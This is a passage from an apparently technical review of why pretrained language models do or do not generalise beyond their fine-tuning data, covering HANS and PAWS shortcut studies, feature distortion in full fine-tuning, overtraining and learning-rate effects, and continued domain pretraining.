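HANS contains 30,000 pairs that McCoy and colleagues generated from templates. The hypothesis follows in half of them, so a model that always relies on word overlap scores 50%. BERT and three models without its pretraining were almost always right when the shortcut gave the correct answer. When it did not, their accuracy was mostly below 10%. BERT did somewhat better than the others on two of the three shortcuts, but scored 0% on pairs that only swapped the subject and object. Crowdworkers' accuracy was similar whether the hypothesis followed (75%) or not (77%), so they were not using the shortcut.

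Other tests had shown that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues conclude that BERT probably had the necessary grammatical information, but that training on MNLI did too little to make it use that information. When they added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS. It also handled some, but not all, of the sentence types they had left out of the added examples.

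### Learning from rare counterexamples

Later pretrained models did much better on HANS without any added examples. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) investigated why in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They also trained a Transformer with BERT's architecture from scratch, a control that Hendrycks and colleagues lacked.

They also trained models to recognise paraphrases among pairs of questions from the website Quora, and tested them on PAWS. PAWS contains pairs with nearly the same words but often different meanings, such as "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and the same question with "smart" and "dumb" swapped. The table shows accuracies averaged over five training runs.

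| Model | MNLI | HANS | Quora | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Base architecture, from scratch | 67.9 | 49.9 | 83.0 | 40.6 |
| BERT Base | 84.5 | 62.5 | 90.8 | 36.1 |
| BERT Large | 86.2 | 71.4 | 91.3 | 40.1 |
| RoBERTa Base | 87.4 | 74.1 | 91.5 | 42.6 |
| RoBERTa Large | 89.1 | 77.1 | 89.0 | 39.5 |

On HANS, pretraining improved BERT Base by 12.6 points over the same network trained from scratch, and more pretraining text improved it further. On PAWS, pretraining barely helped. BERT Base scored 4.5 points lower there than the network trained from scratch, though it scored 7.8 points higher on Quora. We would expect this pattern if pretraining tightened the fit to the source, but the PAWS test has only 677 pairs, and the larger pretrained models did about as well as the network trained from scratch.

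Tu and colleagues attribute both results to counterexamples in the training data. They count 727 pairs, out of 393,000 in MNLI, in which the hypothesis uses only words from the premise but does not follow from it. McCoy and colleagues count 261, presumably using a stricter definition. Tu and colleagues argue that pretrained models generalise well from these few examples, while a model trained from scratch does not.

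To test this, they took the MNLI pairs whose hypothesis does not follow from the premise, ranked them by word overlap, and removed them from the training data, starting with the highest overlap. After they removed 6.4% of the data, most pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS, no better than models without pretraining. Removing the same number of random examples did not cause this drop. That 6.4% is about 25,000 pairs, far more than the 727 clear counterexamples, so the experiment also removed many pairs that break the pattern only partly.

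The scores on the three parts of HANS point to the same conclusion, since BERT Base did best where the training data had the most counterexamples. About 85% of the 727 counterexamples concern the first shortcut in the earlier table, in which the hypothesis rearranges words from the premise. BERT Base scored 75.8% on that part of HANS, compared with 59.1% on the part about clauses and 52.7% on the part about unbroken runs of words.

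Rare examples also take longer to learn. BERT's accuracy on MNLI stopped improving after about three passes through the training data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. Earlier researchers had stopped sooner and got only 53.8% on HANS. Training on MNLI for longer thus improved accuracy on the unfamiliar HANS test, whereas overfitting would be expected to lower it.

The counterexamples in the Quora data are fewer (247) and harder to learn from. PAWS questions average 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 for HANS sentences. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on almost 12,000 examples from each test, every model quickly reached 100% on HANS but had difficulty reaching 90% on PAWS.

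Training on several related datasets at once raised BERT Base's score on PAWS from 36.1% to 45.9%. When the researchers removed 228 counterexamples from the Quora data, the score fell to 38.2%. Removing counterexamples from one of the added datasets made little difference. The extra datasets evidently helped the model learn from the few counterexamples in the Quora data rather than replacing them.

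### Whether the language results fit the rule

Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider these findings consistent with their own. They compare the findings to the exception in the tint experiment, where pretrained models also learned more from a few examples that broke the pattern. They suggest that in both cases pretraining helps to a limited extent by improving extrapolation but does not remove the underlying bias.

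This interpretation is reasonable, but it makes the rule less precise. MNLI contains sentence pairs like those in HANS, so the shift is in-support by the original definition, and pretraining should not have helped. If rare inputs count as almost outside the support, the rule can't predict anything until it specifies how rare they must be. Removing the counterexamples from MNLI puts HANS further outside the support, so pretraining should have been able to help more, but its advantage disappeared.

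This result is consistent with the theorem. Suppose one feature records whether a hypothesis reuses the premise's words, another records whether the two sentences match on who did what, and the features always occur together in training. Training on four examples at (1, 1), three positive and one negative, brings the sum of the two weights to 1.10 but leaves their difference unchanged. Weights that start at (0, 0) end at (0.55, 0.55), so a pair with word overlap alone, at (1, 0), scores 0.55 and the model wrongly accepts it. Weights that start at (−1, 1) end at (−0.45, 1.55), so the same pair scores −0.45 and the model correctly rejects it.

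Without any counterexamples, pretraining could therefore protect a model from a shortcut only by giving it a strong initial bias toward the right feature. BERT and RoBERTa apparently lacked such a bias. Predicting missing words may teach a model grammar without teaching it to use grammar, rather than word overlap, to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

The image experiments leave several questions about text open. Researchers can tint every test image and know that the tint is new. In text, almost every sentence is new as a whole but most of its words are familiar, so whether a kitchen review lies outside the support of book reviews depends on which features one counts. Cohen-Wang and colleagues could also compare their pretrained models with dozens of accurate models trained from scratch. Tu and colleagues had only one from-scratch Transformer of their own, which scored almost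 17 points below BERT Base on MNLI, so they could not have measured effective robustness reliably. Pretraining on captioned images may also give a model different initial biases from pretraining on text alone.

### Shortcuts in larger language models

Models with far more pretraining still learn shortcuts when no labelled example contradicts them. Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B, about 20 times the size of BERT Large, on generated sentence pairs. In one version of the data, a pair had full word overlap exactly when the hypothesis followed from the premise. Accuracy on the HANS pairs that contradict this pattern fell towards zero. Generated data without this deliberate bias did not consistently make the model worse on HANS, probably because the link between word overlap and the label was only slightly stronger than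 in MNLI.

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) filtered restaurant reviews so that every review mentioning "ambiance" was positive and every other review was negative. The model learned to predict a positive rating whenever "ambiance" appeared.

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found that unfamiliar pairings of grammar and subject hurt their largest model about as much as their smallest. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters to complete facts, using a different grammatical pattern for each type of fact. When they asked for the same facts using a pattern from another subject area, accuracy fell from 93% to 42% for the smallest model and from 94% to 40% for the largest. The sentences were deliberately vague, stating only that two things were related, so the pattern was one of the few clues to which fact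 was being requested. The drop therefore probably exaggerates how much these models would rely on grammar when a question is clear.

Shortcuts have a smaller effect in ordinary data. In *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025) found that when a hypothesis follows from its premise, its verbs tend to be more common words. They divided a test set into pairs that fit this pattern and pairs that break it, and scored how well models separated true inferences from false ones, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Fine-tuning Llama 3 8B on inference examples raised its score from 74.0 to 85.2 on pairs that fit the pattern, but only from 61.7 to 62.5 on pairs that break it.

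Cheng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning made the model rely more on word frequency. The gap almost doubled, but the score on the pairs that break the pattern did not fall. Across four models, that score changed by between −2.8 and +1.6 points, so fine-tuning had little effect on performance on these pairs.

All four models also did worse on these pairs before fine-tuning, by 8 to 14 points, so pretraining may already have taught them the shortcut. The shortcut is partly sound, because general words are more common than specific ones, and a specific statement like "X whispers to Y" does imply the more general "X talks to Y". Pretraining can also teach patterns that have no such justification. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports that accidental associations in training corpora lead language models to make confident errors, and that these errors persist in larger models.

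A misleading pattern in the labelled data does not always lower accuracy. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) inserted such patterns into 10% or 90% of the training examples for Llama models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. For instance, the correct answers to questions about a document might all contain an irrelevant date. Across 162 trained models, accuracy was often lower at 90% than at 10%, but in many cases accuracy on arithmetic stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models may have been more robust, though Shuieh and colleagues call this inconclusive.

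More varied labelled data can reduce a model's reliance on misleading patterns that the data do not specifically target. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images and found that even the best often relied on such patterns. Fine-tuning on artificial examples that broke some of these patterns improved performance on others that the models had not seen in training, but somewhat reduced overall performance. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers also reduces reliance on misleading patterns. Both methods are applied after pretraining, and neither study shows that a larger pretraining corpus would have the same effect.

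## How fine-tuning keeps or loses what pretraining gave

In the logistic regression example, training on book reviews could not change the weight of a word that never occurred in them, so the word kept its weight from pretraining. This protection is weaker in neural networks because their layers depend on one another, and an adjustment that suits book reviews can make the model worse on kitchen reviews. A model that does badly in an unseen domain may therefore have learned useful features in pretraining and lost them during fine-tuning.

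### Training every layer or only the last

In a classifier built on a pretrained network, the pretrained layers turn each input into a list of numbers, called its features, and a new final layer, called the head, turns the features into a prediction. Full fine-tuning updates both the pretrained layers and the head, while linear probing trains only the head.

Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the two methods on ten shifts between image datasets, tuning each method on the source data alone. They also tried a combination that trains the head first and then all the layers. In DomainNet, for example, the models trained on sketches and had to classify photographs, clip art and paintings. In Living-17, they trained on some kinds of bear, such as black bears, and had to recognise others, such as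 polar bears. The table gives accuracies.

| Test data | All layers | Head only | Head first, then all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six source datasets | 85.1 | 82.9 | 85.7 |
| Average of ten shifted datasets | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| DomainNet, shifted | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| Living-17, shifted | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| CIFAR-10.1, a close copy of its source | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |

Full fine-tuning scored 2 points higher than linear probing on the source data and 7 points lower on the shifted data. Both methods started from the same pretrained network, so the difference comes from the fine-tuning and isn't evidence that pretraining tightened the fit to the source. Both also did better than training from scratch, so full fine-tuning lost only part of what pretraining had provided.

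Linear probing scored higher than full fine-tuning on eight of the ten shifts, but three of those (DomainNet and two variants of ImageNet) account for most of its average lead. On DomainNet, full fine-tuning also scored about 5 points lower on the source sketches, possibly because there were only about 20,000 of them to train on. Part of its 24-point deficit on the other pictures may therefore not come from worse transfer. Full fine-tuning scored higher on the other two shifts, CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-V2, whose creators had tried to reproduce the source datasets.

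### How fine-tuning distorts good features

To explain these results, Kumar and colleagues analyse a network with two linear layers. It predicts v · Bx, where the matrix B turns the input x into features and v is the head. Even if B is excellent after pretraining, full fine-tuning can go wrong in four steps:

1. The head starts at zero or at random values, so the first predictions are poor.
2. The large errors produce large gradients, which change the head and the features together.
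3. The features change only for inputs that resemble the training data.
4. The head settles on values that suit the changed features, and these values are wrong for inputs whose features have not changed.

The third step follows from the gradient of the squared error:

∇_B L = 2 Σ (v · Bx − y) v xᵀ, summed over the training examples

As in logistic regression, the updates never change how B treats an input perpendicular to all the training inputs. This is harmful here because familiar and unfamiliar inputs share one head.

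A small example with invented numbers shows the effect. The input counts two phrases, "excellent" and "a breeze", which pretraining has made equally positive, with feature weights of (1, 1). A review that contains either phrase once should get a score of 2. The labelled book reviews contain only "excellent", so each is the point (1, 0). The head v starts at 0.

Linear probing raises v to 2. Full fine-tuning raises both v and b₁, the feature weight of "excellent", and stops when v · b₁ = 2. Each grows at a rate proportional to the other, so for very small steps v² − b₁² keeps its initial value of −1. Solving the two equations gives v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60.

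| Method | Head | Feature weights | Score for "excellent" | Score for "a breeze" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| All layers | 1.25 | (1.60, 1) | 2 | 1.25 |
| Head first, then all layers | 2 | (1, 1) | 2 | 2 |

Stopping early would not help, because the score for "a breeze" starts at 0 and never exceeds its final value of 1.25. Kumar and colleagues proved a more general version of this result and checked it on real networks. Even when they used the shifted test data to choose the learning rate and stopping point, full fine-tuning averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for linear probing.

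Training the head first removes the cause of the problem, because the errors and gradients are already small by the time the other layers start to change. On Living-17, the features of the source images moved about 17 times less than in ordinary fine-tuning. Training the head takes little compute.

The measurements fit the third step less well. In ordinary fine-tuning, the features of the shifted Living-17 images moved only 11% less than those of the source images. The theory correctly predicts that the features of unfamiliar inputs move less, but they still moved substantially, so the linear model probably captures only part of what happens in a deep network.

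Linear probing also needs good pretrained features, because freezing a network's layers preserves their faults too. With an older pretrained network that was 10 points less accurate on ImageNet, full fine-tuning scored 71% on the shifted Living-17 images, while linear probing scored 66%.

Feature distortion cannot explain the 2019 summarisation result, because Wang and colleagues froze BERT. If their summariser overfitted, the overfitting happened in the network they trained on top, which was much larger than a single layer.

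### Fine-tuning on a few examples or putting them in the prompt

A language model can be fine-tuned without a randomly initialised head, because it already has an output layer that predicts words. In pattern-based fine-tuning, researchers turn each example into a question and train the model to give the correct answer, "Yes" or "No", a higher probability. They can also put the labelled examples in the prompt and leave the weights unchanged, which cannot distort any features.

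Awadalla and colleagues found that prompted models did unusually well on unseen question-answering data. In *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) point out that most such comparisons set very large prompted models against much smaller fine-tuned ones. GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, is 500 times the size of RoBERTa-large. The researchers therefore tested both methods on the same models, seven versions of Meta's OPT with 125 million to 30 billion parameters. They gave each model 16 labelled examples, either as training data or in its prompt, and repeated this with ten different sets of examples.

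The examples came from MNLI or from RTE, a smaller dataset for the same inference task, and the models were tested on the unseen part of HANS in which the hypothesis rearranges the premise's words. At 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning scored 8 to 12 points higher than prompting on average. At 30 billion, the two methods were level with MNLI examples, and fine-tuning was 2 points behind with RTE examples. In smaller models, the two methods differed by at most about 3 points, mostly because neither did much better than guessing. A second family of models, Pythia, gave similar results with RTE examples, with fine-tuning ahead by up to 8 points at the same model size.

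These averages use the version of each model that did best on the source data. The paper's conclusion that fine-tuning also does better at 30 billion parameters seems to rest on other results, for which Mosbach and colleagues picked the best version by its score on the unseen test. That choice matters because accuracy on HANS sometimes swung widely during a single training run. They found that 50 labelled examples from the unseen test were enough to identify the good versions, but a developer with those examples no longer faces a wholly unseen domain.

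Pattern-based fine-tuning also did better overall than fine-tuning with a new random head. This is consistent with the feature-distortion account but does not confirm it, because a new head also has to learn what the labels mean from only 16 examples.

With larger training sets, the bigger models scored higher on both HANS and the source data, while the smallest models improved only on the source data. Fitting the labelled data more closely was therefore not harmful in itself, at least for models large enough to learn more than the shortcut. The paraphrase experiment was much less informative, because only 10 of the 70 fine-tuned models did better than always choosing the most common label, even on the source data.

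### Whether needing fewer labels makes a model more robust

If fine-tuning can do damage, a model that needs less of it might transfer better. A model trained on only a few examples also has less chance to pick up the dataset's quirks. In SNLI, for instance, the word "cat" is a spurious sign that two sentences contradict each other, and a model cannot learn this from a sample that doesn't contain the word.

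Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, tested this idea on 14 datasets for inference, sentiment and question answering. They trained each model on samples of different sizes, then plotted how many labelled examples it needed to reach a given source score and how it scored on unseen data at that point. Comparing models at equal source scores serves the same purpose as effective robustness. They made three changes that might reduce the need for labels.

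| Change | Fewer labels needed? | Average unseen score at an equal source score |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern-based fine-tuning of BERT Base | Yes, for small samples | Higher for inference and sentiment, for small samples only |
| Larger versions of BERT | Yes | Higher for sentiment, about the same for inference and question answering |
| More pretraining text for RoBERTa | Yes | Higher for inference and sentiment, about the same for question answering |

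The last row gives unusually direct evidence about pretraining because its three RoBERTa models differed only in the amount of pretraining text (10 million, 100 million or 1 billion tokens). With more text, scores on unseen inference and sentiment data rose by more than expected from the gains in source scores, which favours broad transfer over a tighter fit to the training domains. The comparison leaves out models with no pretraining, and its largest corpus is only a third the size of BERT's.

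Results on individual pairs of datasets often differed from the averages. More pretraining text did not help with unseen question-answering data on average, but it did help with BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Larger BERT models trained on the short film reviews of SST-2 were less robust when tested on the long reviews of IMDb. They did better than smaller models on the short reviews but not on the long ones. Liu and colleagues attribute this to length, because a model can't learn to judge several paragraphs at once from the labelled data.

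Using no labelled examples did not guarantee robustness either. In unseen domains, a model that was simply asked for the answer scored on or below the trend for pattern-based fine-tuning. Pattern-based fine-tuning lost its own advantage after about 1,000 labelled examples for inference and 130 for sentiment.

### One model on seven unseen test sets

Mosbach and colleagues' main finding depends heavily on HANS, and a model that transfers to one unseen dataset may not transfer to others. Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned OPT and OLMo 2 models on at most 128 examples from either SNLI or MNLI and tested them on seven other inference datasets. They used pattern-based fine-tuning, so their experiments do not test what Kumar and colleagues found with randomly initialised heads.

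The table gives the average accuracies of the two largest models after three training runs on 128 SNLI examples. Each task has two possible answers, so guessing scores 50%.

| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (source) | 96.1 | 98.0 |
| MNLI | 86.0 | 84.1 |
| SciTail, from science questions | 76.8 | 60.7 |
| RTE | 70.7 | 70.9 |
| HANS | 58.8 | 66.7 |
| ANLI, written to fool models | 53.0 | 65.4 |
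| WNLI | 52.0 | 73.9 |
| PAWS | 49.7 | 69.6 |

OPT 30B appears to transfer well if it is tested only on MNLI, and not at all if it is tested only on PAWS. Which model looks better also depends on the test set. OPT is 16 points ahead of the other model on SciTail and 20 points behind it on PAWS, although their source scores are only 2 points apart.

Boglioni and colleagues then asked whether progress on one unseen set tends to accompany progress on another during fine-tuning. A plain correlation would be misleading, since nearly every score rises as the model learns the task. They therefore measured partial correlation, which removes the part of each unseen score that the source score predicts. For each unseen set d, they fitted a curve f_d that predicts the unseen score from the source score, and calculated what was left over at each checkpoint t (a saved version of the model):

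residual_d(t) = unseen score_d(t) − f_d(source score(t))

The partial correlation of two test sets is the correlation between their residuals. A residual resembles effective robustness, except that the curve comes from fine-tuning a single model rather than from training many models from scratch. The next table uses invented scores at four checkpoints to show why the adjustment matters.

| Source score | Set A | Set B | Residual on A | Residual on B |
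|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 52 | 38 | +2 | −2 |
| 70 | 58 | 52 | −2 | +2 |
| 80 | 68 | 62 | −2 | +2 |
| 90 | 82 | 68 | +2 | −2 |

The best-fitting lines put scores on A 10 below the source score and scores on B 20 below it. Scores on the two sets have a correlation of 0.94, which suggests that the sets measure nearly the same ability. But their partial correlation, controlling for source score, is −1, so whenever the model does better on A than its source score predicts, it does worse than predicted on B.

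The real data showed no consistent pattern. The same two test sets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and the correlations did not grow stronger with model size. Some of this may be noise, because each estimate rests on three short training runs whose results could differ greatly. For example, after training on MNLI, OLMo 2 32B averaged 81.8% on SNLI with a spread of almost 25 points either way.

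Accuracies vary too much between unseen test sets to support general conclusions from just one. Fine-tuning may match prompting on HANS but fall behind it on PAWS or SciTail, and a gain from pretraining on one film-review dataset may not extend to reviews of kitchen goods. An average over several sets is safer, though it still depends on which sets the researchers picked.

We also cannot be sure that all seven test sets were new to the models. Boglioni and colleagues checked whether the pretraining text had included the test examples, but most of their checks were inconclusive. The models had evidently not memorised whole test sets, or their scores would have been far higher.

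### Whether longer pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

The damage described so far depended on how developers fine-tuned the model, but it may also depend on how long they pretrained it. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model, from different points in its pretraining. They fine-tuned each version on Anthropic-HH, a collection of requests and preferred answers, using the learning rate that worked best for that version.

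Before fine-tuning, one language model kept improving up to its last version, at 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, that version did worse than the one from 2.3 trillion tokens, by up to 3% on following instructions and about 2% on standard tests of reasoning and knowledge. It did only as well as the version with half as much pretraining. Models with 7 billion parameters showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens, but they had far fewer tokens per parameter, so a decline might still appear with longer training.

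Springer and colleagues call the standard tests out-of-distribution because they differ from the fine-tuning task. A fall in these scores means that the model has forgotten general abilities. The researchers did not test whether a sentiment classifier also becomes worse at moving from book reviews to reviews of kitchen goods.

They also pretrained much smaller models, with 15 to 90 million parameters, on 4 to 128 billion tokens. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained, and so did fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. Eventually the extra damage outweighed the benefit of more pretraining. A lower learning rate could prevent this, but sometimes the model then learned the new task less well.

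Their theoretical explanation uses a linear network that learns its features one at a time. Suppose the pretraining task requires a feature of strength p, and the fine-tuning task requires the same feature at strength q. If pretraining ends before the network learns the feature, its strength stays at zero even during fine-tuning, and it adds p² to the error on the pretraining task. If the network learns the feature during pretraining, fine-tuning moves its strength from p to q, and it adds (q − p)² instead, which is larger than p² whenever q is more than twice p. With p = 1 and q = 3, the extra pretraining raises the final error on the pretraining task from 1 to 4, although it also lets the network learn the fine-tuning task properly.

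### Replies from 2026

Springer and colleagues acknowledge a confound in the OLMo-1B comparison. Developers usually lower the learning rate as pretraining goes on, so the later versions had both trained on more text and reached a lower learning rate. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, argue that the falling learning rate is what makes models fragile.

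Their argument depends on sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upwards around the trained weights. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, the loss on the pretraining text rises by approximately

½ Δᵀ H Δ

where H is the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Four times the curvature therefore means four times the forgetting for the same movement. A high learning rate keeps training out of sharp regions. On a simple curve ½hx², a step at learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηh, so the steps overshoot by more and more once the curvature h exceeds 2/η. Lowering η lets training settle where the curvature is higher.

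Rofin and colleagues examined SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and Apertus (8 billion), whose developers had held the learning rate constant for most of pretraining and then lowered it. Estimated sharpness stayed steady while the learning rate was constant and rose steeply once the rate began to fall. In SmolLM3, forgetting after fine-tuning also jumped at that point. They describe this evidence as correlational. They also found that a low learning rate during fine-tuning preserved more of a model's general abilities, even among models that fitted the new data equally well.

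Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, pretrained models with 1 and 8 billion parameters under several learning-rate schedules. Compared with the best schedule that lowered the rate, a constant rate left the 1-billion-parameter model 1.7 points worse before fine-tuning but 0.3 points better after it. The 8-billion-parameter model was 0.8 points worse before and 1.1 points better after. These gains are small, but they show that the model that scores best after pretraining is not always the best one to fine-tune.

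The learning rate is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In their small-model experiments, Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in every run, long or short, and models trained on more text were still more fragile. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (Watts, Li and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the 2025 paper, found the same under the standard training recipe.

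They also found that sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) can prevent much of the damage. SAM computes each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher, which steers training towards flatter regions. They pretrained models with 60 million parameters on 192 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them on computer code. For the same performance on code, the loss on the original kind of text rose by about 0.5 with the standard optimiser and by 0.1 with SAM. SAM's advantage grew with the amount of pretraining text.

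SAM roughly doubles the computation needed for training, but it also works when used only near the end. Watts and colleagues took a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens and trained it with SAM on 50 billion more. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems, it lost 31% less of its general ability than one trained on the same extra text with the standard optimiser.

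## Continuing pretraining on text from one domain

Developers often add a stage between broad pretraining and fine-tuning, in which they keep training the model to predict words, but only on unlabelled text from one domain. This continued pretraining also tests how much the broad stage covered. If the model already learned most of what it needs for reviews of kitchen products from the original corpus, training on a few million more should add little. A large gain would suggest that the corpus contained too little text of that kind, or that the model had not learned enough from it.

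### Four domains and eight tasks

In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) continued pretraining the base version of RoBERTa separately on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news and Amazon reviews, with a single pass over 2 to 8 billion tokens each time. They then fine-tuned each of the four models on two classification tasks from its own domain.

To check whether any extra text would help, whatever its subject, the researchers also tested each task with a model that had continued its pretraining on an unrelated domain. For example, they tested the computer science model on news tasks. The table gives F1 scores averaged over five runs. Its last column gives results for a third kind of text, the task's own training examples without their labels.

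| Domain | Task: identify ... | RoBERTa | Plus domain text | Plus unrelated text | Plus the task's own text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | how chemicals and proteins interact | 81.9 | 84.2 | 79.4 | 82.6 |
| Biomedical | the role of a sentence in an abstract | 87.2 | 87.6 | 86.9 | 87.7 |
| Computer science | the purpose of a citation | 63.0 | 75.4 | 66.4 | 67.4 |
| Computer science | relations between scientific terms | 77.3 | 80.8 | 79.2 | 79.3 |
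| News | partisan articles | 86.6 | 88.2 | 76.4 | 90.4 |
| News | an article's topic | 93.9 | 93.9 | 93.5 | 94.5 |
| Reviews | helpful reviews | 65.1 | 66.5 | 65.1 | 68.5 |
| Reviews | the sentiment of film reviews | 95.0 | 95.4 | 94.1 | 95.5 |

Domain text raised the average score by 4.7 points on the four scientific tasks and by 0.9 on the other four. The researchers had expected such a difference after comparing the most common words in each domain with those in text like RoBERTa's original corpus. News and reviews shared many words with that text, and scientific papers shared far fewer. Extra pretraining on product reviews and online comments did not help in *WILDS*, which fits the same pattern.

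Continued pretraining on unrelated text lowered the average score over all eight tasks by 1.1 points, so the gains came from the relevance of the text rather than its quantity. Only the two computer science tasks improved, and their unrelated text was news.

The size of the scientific gain is uncertain because most of it comes from the citation task, which has only 139 test examples. Domain text raised the score on that task by 12.4 points on the test data but only 1.9 on the validation data, where the average gain across the four scientific tasks was about 2 points. The lack of gain on news topics and the small gain on film reviews are also hard to interpret. RoBERTa already scored about 94 and 95 on these tasks, so it had little room to improve however well its corpus covered those domains.

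### Text from the task itself

Gururangan and colleagues pretrained on each task's own unlabelled training set, going over it 100 times and hiding different words on each pass. This helped on all eight tasks and beat pretraining on the much larger domain corpus on five of them.

A small amount of text closely matched to the task can help more than a much larger amount from the broader domain. Trained on 500 labelled sentences from medical abstracts, RoBERTa scored 79.3 at identifying each sentence's role. Continuing its pretraining on 47 gigabytes of biomedical papers raised this to 82.5, while continuing it on 27 megabytes of unlabelled sentences from the same collection of abstracts raised it to 83.4.

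But this kind of pretraining did not carry over well to other tasks in the same domain. After pretraining on the sentences from medical abstracts, RoBERTa scored 80.4 on the chemical and protein task, below the 81.9 it reached with no extra pretraining, even though both tasks use biomedical text. Pretraining on text this narrow can therefore produce the tight fit that Wang and colleagues attributed to BERT in their summarisation study, although BERT's own corpus was far broader.

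### What happens in other domains

Gururangan and colleagues also measured how well each of the four adapted models predicted hidden words in the other three domains. The adapted model did worse than the original RoBERTa in 11 of the 12 combinations and equally well in the other. For example, training on biomedical papers lowered the loss on such papers from 1.32 to 0.99 but raised it on news from 1.08 to 1.69. The model trained on news also became slightly worse at news (1.08 to 1.16), so some of the increase in loss probably came from restarting the training and not from using text from a single domain.

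In *M2D2*, Reid, Zhong and colleagues (2022) examined the same trade-off with much finer domains. Their dataset contains 8.5 billion tokens from Wikipedia and academic papers, divided into 145 domains within 22 broader fields. They continued pretraining a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on either a whole field (such as technology) or a single domain within it (such as computing).

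They measured the results in perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 20 means the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely next tokens, so lower is better. The table gives averages for Wikipedia.

| Continued pretraining on | Perplexity on the chosen domain or field | Perplexity on other Wikipedia fields |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original GPT-2) | 26.5 | 26.5 |
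| A broad field | 20.7 | 23.3 |
| One domain | 19.8 | 26.1 |
| The field, then the domain | 18.8 | 25.7 |

Training on a single domain improved predictions in that domain more than training on the whole field did, despite using less text, but barely improved them in other domains. Training on a broad field lowered perplexity by 12.7 points on academic papers and 5.8 on Wikipedia. Reid and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-2 had trained on less academic text, which is consistent with the larger gains on scientific tasks in the RoBERTa experiment.

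Performance improved in some other fields and got much worse in others. After training on mathematics papers, GPT-2's perplexity fell from 25.5 to 13.6 on papers about nonlinear science but rose from 35.1 to 66.1 on papers about art. Shared vocabulary predicted much of this variation. Reid and colleagues listed the 1,000 most common nouns in each domain, and did the same for verbs, adjectives and names. The more of these words a Wikipedia domain shared with the rest of the dataset, the better a model trained on it did on other domains. For example, training on articles about human activities lowered perplexity on articles about society from 24.5 to 20.1, while training on articles about religion lowered perplexity on mathematics articles only from 26.6 to 26.0. This is a correlation, and it may partly reflect shared topics or style.

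A shared subject was not enough for transfer between the two sources. The next table shows perplexity on four Wikipedia fields after training on other Wikipedia fields (averaged) or on academic papers about the closest subject.

| Wikipedia field | Original GPT-2 | After other Wikipedia fields | After papers on the matching subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.6 | 22.7 | 29.6 |
| Technology | 27.8 | 25.3 | 29.5 |
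| Culture | 27.5 | 24.6 | 26.8 |
| Philosophy | 26.2 | 22.9 | 27.0 |

Continued pretraining on mathematics papers made GPT-2 worse at predicting Wikipedia's mathematics articles, while training on Wikipedia articles about other subjects made it better. Reid and colleagues write that training on papers always did worse than no extra training, but their figures for culture are an exception. Style and format seem to matter at least as much as subject, so training on engineering papers about kettles is unlikely to help much with customer reviews of kettles.

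The damage also depends on how varied the added text is. Yıldız, Punia and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models*, trained GPT-2 models on 159 of these domains one after another, then tested the final model on all of them. The smallest model's average perplexity fell only from 27.9 to 27.5 when similar domains were placed next to each other, but fell to 22.5 when the domains were in random order. The largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from 17.4 to about 15.3 with either order.

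Further training on text from one domain helped the largest model about as much as the smallest. When Yıldız and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model on each domain, perplexity fell by 27% for the smallest model and 28% for the largest, with smaller reductions for the two sizes in between.

### Sentences that group by domain

Aharoni and Goldberg (2020), in *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, tested whether a pretrained model's representations separate domains even before anyone specialises it. They took 2,000 sentences from each of five sources: film subtitles, medical documents, European Union law, translations of the Koran and software manuals. They averaged BERT's vectors for the words in each sentence, then used a standard clustering algorithm to sort the 10,000 averages into five groups without using the source labels.

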